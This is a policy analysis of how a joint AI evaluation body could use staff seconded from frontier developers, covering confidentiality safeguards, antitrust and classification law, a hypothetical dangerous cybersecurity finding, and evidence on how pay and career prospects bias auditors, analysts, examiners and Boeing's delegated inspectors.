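The danger of leaked questions is serious enough that secondees should mostly write tests the body plans to publish and leave the secret ones to permanent staff, though there will be exceptions. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when a danger may be close and no good test for it exists, speed matters more and the quickest organisation should write one. That will often be a developer. For the dangers that matter most to prevent, Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable bodies to play a bigger part when both companies and third parties have poor incentives.

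Secondees could also advise on an evaluation without deciding its result. If a model behaved strangely in a test, permanent staff could describe the behaviour to a secondee from a rival developer, without naming the model, and ask whether it looked like a real ability or a fault in the test. The secondee would answer in writing, and the permanent staff would decide what to report. An outside reviewer could later compare her answers about different companies' models to see whether she had favoured her own employer's.

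## How can secondees see competitors' secrets without carrying them home?

An engineer who reads even an anonymous description of a rival's model learns something about how far the rival has got. A joint body can't prevent this entirely, because its testers have to see the models, but it can limit what each secondee sees and what they work on after they return to their employers.

### What an evaluator could learn

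The harm from a leak depends on what gets out and who receives it.

| Information | If a competitor gets it | If a foreign state gets it | If the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to an unreleased model** | Copies its abilities by training on its answers | Does the same, or uses it to plan attacks | Criminals use it before its safeguards are ready |
| **Weights** | Has the finished model without paying to train it | Runs it with the safeguards removed | Anyone can do the same, and nobody can recall the copies |
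| **Architecture** (the model's internal design) | Saves months of experiments | Gets more out of scarce chips | Little direct danger, but competitors read it too |
| **Training methods** | Improves every later model | Catches up with leading developers | Developers with weaker safeguards gain the same abilities |
| **Safety incidents** | Fixes the same fault, or uses the news to win customers | Learns which safeguards fail | People get a useful warning, and a few try to repeat the incident |
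| **Release plans** | Times its own release to suit | Knows when to try to steal the model | Investors trade on the news |
| **Dangerous findings** | Checks its own model, or learns how to build the ability | Gets help with a weapon | Criminals get the same help |

Most tests need only access to the model, but a competitor could use that access to ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Distillation takes far more answers than a tester could remember, so a joint body can guard against it fairly well by logging every question and limiting how many are asked.

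Evaluators sometimes need to know how a developer trained a model, for instance to check whether the training data included the test questions. A permanent employee of the body could ask the developer and pass on a yes or no, so secondees from rival developers would not have to read the list of training data.

Competitors should hear about some of the items in the table. If one developer's model can help with a biological weapon, every other developer should check its own models. The body therefore needs a way to warn them without revealing the first developer's training secrets or release date.

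### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose Karen Holt learns during her secondment that a rival tried ten ways of training a model and that seven failed. Calder, her home employer, is planning the same ten experiments at $5 million each. After she returns, she tells nobody what she learned, as she promised, but she is unenthusiastic in meetings about those seven, so Calder drops them and saves $35 million. She may not even have noticed that she was influencing the decision.

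Governments have also had the same trouble with secrets that people carry home in their memories. Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos during the Second World War to help build the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress barred the US government from sharing nuclear weapons information, even with Britain. Several of the scientists then worked on a British bomb, and the design that Britain tested in 1952 closely resembled one they had helped with in America.

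American courts have occasionally accepted that people may use a former employer's secrets without meaning to. In 1995 an appeals court upheld an order keeping a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker Oats for about five months, because he could hardly avoid using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. But a California court rejected this reasoning in 2002, and several of the leading developers are in California, so a joint body would have to write any limits on returning secondees into the secondment agreement.

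### Limiting what secondees see

The easiest protection is to give access only to the secondees who need it. If five of a body's 40 secondees test a model and the computers lock out everyone else, the other 35 learn much less that they could take back to their employers. But fewer people can then spot a mistake.

A clean team is a restricted group that may see competitors' sensitive information and passes on only approved conclusions. Companies planning a merger often use one, since they remain competitors until the deal closes. In a joint AI body, the clean team would receive the raw results and draft a conclusion. A lawyer would then remove anything a competitor could use before the rest of the body read the draft.

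Merging companies usually fill their clean teams with outside consultants or with employees who have no say over products or prices. By that standard Holt is a bad choice, because she will go back to building Calder's models. Permanent staff should make up the clean team, and secondees could advise it.

The body could also run its tests on the developer's machines, so that the weights stay there. But the developer might then see the body's secret tests and train its next model on them. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they process it. In principle, this should hide the weights from the testers and the tests from the developer, though the testers would still see the model's answers.

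Reports that state only conclusions protect developers' secrets better than detailed ones. A competitor learns much less from "The model did not reach the threshold for biological risk" than from a score for each test with sample answers. But without those details, everyone else has less reason to believe the report. Developers already have some rights to redact embedded evaluators' reports, and publishing only conclusions would make outside checking even harder.

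When a secondee leaves, the joint body can use an exit review to recover devices, check for unusual downloads and list the evaluations they worked on. That list determines which jobs the secondee should avoid for a while. Calder should receive only a list of forbidden tasks, because the reasons would reveal what its rivals were doing.

Only limits on the next assignment deal with what the secondee remembers. Release plans may be out of date in three months, but a good training method can stay valuable for a year or more. If Holt spent six months on Calder's office software after a one-year posting, Calder would be without her in her usual role for 18 months. The guaranteed return job with access to new models, proposed earlier, would also have to wait, so the agreement should protect her pay and hold that job open until the limit ends.

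Long work restrictions make little sense after short visits of the kind the nuclear industry uses. A six-month restriction after a two-week visit would mean 13 weeks of restricted work for every week of testing. Short-term visitors from a developer should therefore use only shared tools and published tests.

### METR's six confidentiality levels

METR has published an unusually detailed account of how it keeps developers' secrets. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Staff put the level in the names of documents and chat channels, and software stopped them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone had marked it for external sharing.

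METR applies its strictest rules to unreleased models. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers, and they keep their code for it in a separate, secret copy.

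New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interrogation. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a public prediction market. Saying "we don't have access to that model" is also a slip, because declining to comment on the next model then suggests that METR has access to it. Staff log slips and near misses and review each one.

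METR's security controls include approved devices, a list of permitted programs, automatic alerts for unusual activity, and security tests and audits at least once a year.

Most of this would suit a joint body, but METR designed its confidentiality rules mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computers, and its researchers aren't on loan from developers. Limiting who knows what would also help with secondees, but codenames can't stop an engineer who legitimately learned a secret from taking it back to their employer.

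Codenames would also work less well in a body full of secondees. If Calder's people may not test Calder's models, their colleagues can see who has stepped back from "playful-panda" and work out whose model it is. They could also guess its release date, because developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. The body could disguise these absences by regularly giving a few people from every developer other work, but that would leave fewer testers when they are already scarce.

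### Why sharing plans can be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

Exchanging plans can do harm even if nobody agrees to anything. Suppose Calder and a second imaginary developer, Marlow, both expect to release a model in June. Each keeps its price low because it fears losing customers to the other. If Holt lets slip that Marlow has postponed until September, Calder can charge customers more all summer. A court might find regular exchanges of this sort unlawful.

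Calder might instead use the extra months for safety tests, but good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites the case as a warning to developers that want to slow down together. The law firm thinks a court would view companies very differently if they jointly funded safety research but each set their own timetable.

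Technical warnings are much safer to share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as a lower antitrust risk than sharing release timing, investment in training or models' capabilities. A joint body has to know release dates to schedule its tests, so its permanent staff, rather than secondees, should keep the calendar.

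Clean teams reduce the legal risk because the people who decide Calder's prices and release dates never see Marlow's. The teams also leave a record of who saw what, which would help if a customer sued. A secondee who moves straight from the clean team to Calder's product planning undoes much of that protection.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the first version of this law in 1984, and SEMATECH later operated under it. It requires courts to judge a genuine joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins a lawsuit over the notified work can recover only their actual losses, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally provides.

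The protection generally doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't need. A project in which secondees build shared testing software would probably fit the law well, but it would be harder to describe a body as joint research if it judged its members' products and recommended delays.

Just Security's article argues that the law does little for AI safety, because researchers who find a danger need to call their counterparts at once and usually have no formal contract with them. That is a good objection for informal contacts, but a joint body would have a written agreement and could notify the government before it opened.

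In 2004 Congress extended some of the same protection to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies taking part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might therefore be protected while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

### Current guidance and the 2026 exemption bill

American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the government withdrew its 2000 guidelines. In them, the government had promised not to challenge collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify anyway. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on new guidance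 in February 2026, but there was no sign of a final version in early December.

Officials have offered to talk. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the department might update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity threats to cover AI, and that no frontier developer had asked for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7 companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that the companies want protection from newcomers.

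OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the company doesn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks seem to be about safety work, not a joint slowdown, which would carry much more legal risk.

The most relevant proposal for secondees is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies exchange information and "assistance", which it defines to include personnel, to deal with certain serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models and loss of control over AI. The bill would probably cover a secondee testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not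 one testing it for racial bias.

To qualify for the bill's exemption, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. A company receiving information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. If Calder put a returning secondee to work on a competitor's ideas, it would lose the exemption. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would have to notify the Justice Department first.

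Just Security's article, whose authors helped shape the bill, supports it. They point out that agency guidance can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. These letters often take months, which is too long for an urgent warning but suitable for a body that is still writing its rules.

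The exemption isn't law. Senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported on December 4 that Congress was due to release the bill's final text within days.

European rules on sharing information are at least as strict. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company that receives a rival's secret plans without objecting may have broken the law, because regulators presume that it will use them. The guidelines recognise clean teams as a safeguard if their members take no part in the company's commercial operations. The guidelines have no chapter on AI safety, so a body with European members would have to rely on the general rules.

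### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum shows how little developers have been willing to share under the present law. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" that get round a model's safeguards
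- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a model
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Only Frontier Model Forum members can take part in the agreement, and their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. Before the agreement, the forum had arranged for Anthropic's jailbreak findings to reach researchers at other companies. Members have since shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

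The list leaves out training methods and release plans. Members have been cautious even about the topics it covers. Meserole testified that they had discussed how to detect distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. A joint body could start by letting secondees report information in the three categories to their home employers, once permanent staff have approved each item.

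### State secrets and spies

Some findings are government secrets as well as company secrets. Under US law, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone writes it down, even outside government. If a model produced such a design in a test, a tester without a security clearance might have no right to keep the results.

Anthropic has avoided part of this problem by letting the government do the secret work. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration tested its models for nuclear risks, then gave the company a list of warning signs that engineers without security clearances could use to build a filter. A joint body could use the same arrangement for its most sensitive tests. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Energy Department run AI evaluations itself, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push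 federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Foreign staff are a harder problem. The US rarely gives clearances to non-citizens, which would keep much of Google DeepMind's London staff out of an American body's classified work. Under export rules, showing even unclassified technology to a foreign citizen inside the US can count as exporting it. In 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days. A body testing either model at the time might have had to take its foreign testers off the work immediately.

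A joint body would also attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. Spies have targeted other inspection bodies. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door.

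Seconded staff can spy for a government. In the 1990s governments lent inspectors to UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq, and the scandal helped bring the commission to an end. The UN's next inspection commission for Iraq employed its inspectors directly. A company is less likely than a government to plant a spy, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit an ordinary secondee, so the body needs its own background checks.

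Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies to tell the evaluators about threats, but not to write their tests. They also propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The body should define these tiers before its first dangerous finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

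Developers are already improvising something similar. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. CNA reports that the White House publicly said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This gave the public a rough idea of the danger, but no way to check the government's assessment.

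### One dangerous finding

Suppose Holt is testing a Marlow model, which the joint body calls "silver-otter", 30 days before its planned release. On a sealed network, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in software that controls pumps at water plants, then writes a program that exploits it.

Holt stops the test and calls the body's security officer, who locks the transcript. Two permanent employees with clearances repeat the test ten times, and the model succeeds in three. They send everything to the government's cybersecurity agency, which contacts the company that makes the software, since only that company can fix it.

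Marlow needs to strengthen its safeguards, but if the government classifies the method, most of Marlow's engineers won't be allowed to read what their own model wrote. A few Marlow employees with clearances could study the transcript and tell their colleagues which kinds of request the model should refuse.

The other four developers need a warning too, because their models may soon be able to do the same. The body tells one safety specialist at each company that a frontier model has found flaws in industrial software. It sends them a harmless version of the test, built around an imaginary pump. The warning doesn't name Marlow or mention that its release may be delayed.

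| Tier | Who sees it | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified details | Cleared staff at the body, the agency and Marlow, and a few engineers at the software company | The flaw and the program | Days 1 to 2 |
| Confidential findings | Marlow's safety team | Which requests to block, and that three of ten attempts succeeded | Day 3 |
| Warning to competitors | One safety specialist at each of the other four developers | The general danger, and how to test for it | Day 5 |
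| Public rating | Everyone | The model poses a high cybersecurity risk | Day 30 |
| Later public account | Everyone | The flaw, without the program | After most plants have installed the fix |

The water plants need 60 days to install the fix, so Marlow agrees to postpone the release by a month. Holt now knows about the delay, which would be useful information for her employer, Calder. When she returns to Calder, her agreement keeps her out of its cybersecurity training and release planning for six months. But a manager might still ask her over lunch whether Calder needs to hurry, and her expression could reveal the answer. If permanent staff had run the test, she would not have learned about the delay.

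## Do pay, career prospects and choice of evaluator change what evaluators report?

Who chooses and pays an evaluator can strongly affect what the evaluator reports, as a field experiment in India showed. Career prospects have less predictable effects. People who hope for a job in the industry they oversee are sometimes stricter than their colleagues, but several studies have found them lenient towards the company that later hired them.

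### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Originally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

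Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

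- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories audited under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories over the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

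Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for a joint AI body that will have few people to choose from.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The drop came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the economists belong to, says air and water emissions fell by 28%, but the original paper found no significant change in air pollution.

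The dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off a factory's power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it only slightly over the limit. Honest AI evaluations might similarly change developers' behaviour only if somebody is prepared to act on them.

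### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which are too small to give clear results.

The parts also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the extra work. A joint body that copied only the cheapest part might get little of the benefit.

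When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise its timing, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their readings there too.

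The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the college staff might have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat readings in 2015. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, says it helped that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the old system wasn't working. AI developers are far from that kind of agreement, since Meta objects to any joint standards body.

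### What a joint AI body could copy

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, much as in Gujarat's old system. A joint body could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund. Most secondees would still get their salaries from a developer, so random assignment would break their link to the company under test but not to their home employer.

The body could afford to repeat some evaluations. If it evaluated 20 models a year and repeated a random 20% of the evaluations, it would run four more. If each took 20 people 20 working days, the four would take about seven people working full time for a year. If someone distorted five reports, there would be a 67% chance that the body repeated at least one of the evaluations behind them.

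But a second team can't check an AI evaluation as easily as a pollution reading. It can confirm that a model answered a dangerous question in 30% of attempts, but it can't as easily settle whether those answers would help a real attacker, or whether the first team should have tried harder to get round the safeguards. An accuracy bonus could even do harm, because a tester who found a danger the second team missed would look inaccurate. If the body pays bonuses at all, it should pay them only for measurements that another team can repeat.

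### When the company under review pays

Credit ratings provide more evidence about payment. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. A low rating can raise a company's borrowing costs, so agencies have a reason to please the companies that bring them the most business.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied borrowers whose debt becomes more expensive if their rating falls. Rating agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially if they were among the agency's most profitable clients. The pattern continued after the main agencies reached settlements with the US government.

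Duflo and colleagues cite an older study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency for their ratings, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency that companies paid seemed to have more business at stake.

Neither study assigned clients to agencies at random, so the evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, but it supports the same conclusion. It also suggests that paying each tester a fixed salary isn't enough, because a director who depended on one developer for 40% of the body's income might be lenient with that developer even if no tester was.

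### Credit analysts who joined companies they rated

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between regulators or evaluators and the companies they oversee. Individual analysts can have a reason to be lenient even if their agency has none, because a company they rate may later offer them a job.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings that departing analysts gave their future employers with those from benchmark agencies. The analysts inflated these ratings before they changed jobs but showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other companies. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation, according to a later summary by the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann.

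A secondee who tests their own employer's model has a similar conflict of interest, but a more certain one, because they already work for the company and the analyst only hopes to. Recusal would keep secondees from testing their employer's model, but it wouldn't prevent bias against competitors. In the year before joining a company they covered, stock analysts tended to set higher price targets for it and to be more pessimistic about its competitors. A secondee from Calder might therefore be too harsh on Marlow, even though they will never work there.

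More encouragingly, Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that better prospects of being hired by an investment bank were associated with ratings that were 38–44% more accurate. The study covered 24,406 ratings by 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Banks may want people who are good at judging risk, and analysts can demonstrate that skill by rating accurately.

The exception again involved future employers. ProMarket, a publication about competition and regulation, reports that in their last year before leaving, the analysts did a worse job of rating securities connected to the banks that hired them. Kempf considers such cases rare. They would be common in a body full of secondees, unless recusal prevented them, because all the secondees would come from developers whose models the body tests.

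### Patent examiners

In the largest study of individual decisions, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million US patent office applications to the examiners who decided them and traced which examiners left to join private law firms. These firms file applications for inventors, so an examiner may be deciding a case filed by a future employer.

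Patent examiners granted 63% of applications overall, but their grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lower estimate controls for consistent differences between examiners and between law firms, so it doesn't just reflect lenient examiners or firms that write good applications. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group, so examiners probably didn't pick easy ones from firms they liked.

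Examiners were also more lenient toward other law firms they might have wanted to join. Examiners later hired by a firm in a given postal area had a grant rate about five percentage points higher for other firms in that area, which never hired them. The effect was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

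Patent examiners could earn much more at a law firm, and supervisors mostly approved junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny. An AI body would probably review a decision to pass a frontier model far more carefully. But the pay gap between public evaluators and developers is much larger than the gap between the patent office and law firms, so the temptation to favor a prospective employer would be stronger.

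If AI evaluators were as lenient as the patent examiners, and every evaluator later joined the developer whose model they had tested, a body that made 20 pass-or-fail decisions a year would wrongly pass about two models a year. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and most evaluators wouldn't join the developer they tested. But one wrongly approved model could matter far more than one undeserved patent.

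The patent results apply better to individual recruits than to secondees, because recruits may have several developers to please, just as the examiners had several nearby law firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals between examiners and firms, but their results don't depend on such deals, since examiners could avoid annoying a possible employer without one.

### Lawyers who became stricter

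Lawyers at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, often leave to defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms.

The lawyers who joined firms that did a lot of SEC defence work had been tougher while at the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for the number of SEC cases defended had handled cases with 28% higher damages than lawyers who joined a typical firm. Their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

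One explanation is that a tough case shows a future employer how skilled the lawyer is. A law firm that defends companies also has little reason to resent a strict prosecutor, because strict enforcement brings in clients. A developer has more reason to resent a strict evaluator, who may delay its product.

Another explanation is that better lawyers win bigger penalties and also get better jobs. deHaan and colleagues' results held up when they tried to account for ability, but they couldn't fully rule out this explanation. They also found signs of leniency, though only on some measures, among lawyers in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

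The biggest gap in the SEC studies is the cases that the SEC never brought. A lawyer could help a future employer's clients most by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of dropped investigations. An AI evaluator could do the same by deciding not to run a test. A joint body should therefore record which tests its staff considered and rejected, as well as the results of those they ran.

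In a smaller group of SEC lawyers, deHaan and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the results of those who had previously worked at private law firms and those who hadn't. This is mildly reassuring about hiring former developer employees, but the lawyers hadn't necessarily handled cases against their old firms' clients, and they probably didn't own shares in companies whose value depended on their work.

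### Bank regulators and the need to recruit

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses more than 35,000 online CVs of current and former US bank regulators. Cochrane (2014), an economist who reviewed the work, notes that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry each year.

More people joined and left the regulators in periods of intense enforcement. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, fewer should have left for banks when enforcement was tough. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern better fits "regulatory schooling", in which complicated and strictly enforced rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable, so banks hire more of them.

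But the study didn't measure individual decisions, so some regulators could have done favours for future employers even if most moved because of their expertise. It also used CVs posted online, which may leave out people who stayed in government and had no need to advertise themselves.

Barring regulators from later working in the industry they oversee could make recruitment harder. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that the share of new bank regulators still in regulation after three years fell from 88% for those who started in 1988 to 64% for those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. A permanent ban on joining developers would carry the same risk for a joint AI body.

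### Why the results differ

Some scholars think the evidence doesn't support a general rule. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive, and *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the effects vary by agency. But much of the variation seems to come from what the future employer gains from a lenient decision.

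| People studied | Where they went | What happened before they left | Closest match in a joint AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit analysts (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia) | Companies they had rated | Inflated ratings for that company only | A secondee testing the home employer's model |
| Moody's analysts (Kempf) | Investment banks | More accurate overall, but less so on the future employer | A recruit who wants to show skill to the whole industry |
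| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Law firms whose applications they had decided | More approvals for that firm and its neighbours | A recruit who hopes one of several developers will hire them |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Law firms that defend companies | Mostly tougher penalties | A recruit who hopes to join an independent auditor |
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Banks and other employers | More departures when enforcement was intense | Staff turnover in the body as a whole |

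An evaluator with many possible employers, some of whom value strictness, has a reason to do careful work. A secondee usually has only one likely employer, and that employer makes the products being tested. The more favourable findings about careers therefore apply less to secondees than to recruits.

A market for independent AI auditors could give recruits a career incentive to test thoroughly, if METR and other evaluators paid well and wanted to hire people known for finding serious flaws. The incentive would be weaker for secondees unless they were willing to leave their developers.

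### Boeing employees who acted for the government

Aviation is a closer comparison for secondees. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees check much of the evidence that a new aircraft meets its rules. The manufacturer still pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they do this work.

The FAA used to approve these people individually, but in 2009 it allowed Boeing to choose and manage them. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

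The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

In its September 2020 investigation report, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It also said Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes failed to represent the agency's interests. In 2013, for example, Boeing staff wanted to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed.

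The committee also published results from a November 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a much smaller sample of 32 employees, and about a third described pressure or other obstacles to their work for the agency.

These figures show that the problem was common, but not how often pressure changed a decision. The surveys had no comparison group, such as engineers on the FAA's payroll, who also face deadlines and demanding managers. The surveys also can't show that having government employees do all the checks would have prevented the crashes. The FAA's own engineers didn't fully understand how MCAS had changed during development.

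There is some evidence of direct interference elsewhere at Boeing. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, alleging that managers at the company's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on employees who inspected aircraft for the agency or had interfered with their work.

### The law after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress tightened the system through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a large manufacturer chooses for this work and provide advisers they can consult. The act bans the manufacturer's managers from interfering with the people chosen, and the FAA can fine managers who do. The FAA must also examine certain new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them.

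Boeing reorganised the group to give ordinary project managers less control over it. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it warned that Boeing could still punish people through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs. Calder had much the same power over Karen Holt.

### The case for delegation

Delegation saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Company engineers also know an aircraft's design in far more detail than a government inspector could easily learn.

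In January 2020 a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the FAA's system was effective and that delegation was an important part of it. The committee wanted improvements but thought delegation should continue. US airlines had an excellent safety record over the previous decade, although pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

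For a joint AI body, the strongest part of this argument is that a frontier developer's staff may be the only people who can quickly explain a strange test result. The argument about staff numbers is weaker, because 36 people could evaluate 20 models a year under the earlier assumptions, while the FAA would need 10,000 extra staff.

Secondees would probably be better protected than the Boeing employees were, because they would work in another organisation's office under different managers, and recusal could keep them away from their employer's models. Boeing's employees judged their own company's aircraft while sitting among the colleagues who had designed it. The Boeing case is therefore stronger evidence against letting developers' staff certify their own models than against lending staff to a joint body. But it also shows that an employer keeps its power over someone's career even when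 that person has an official duty to the public.

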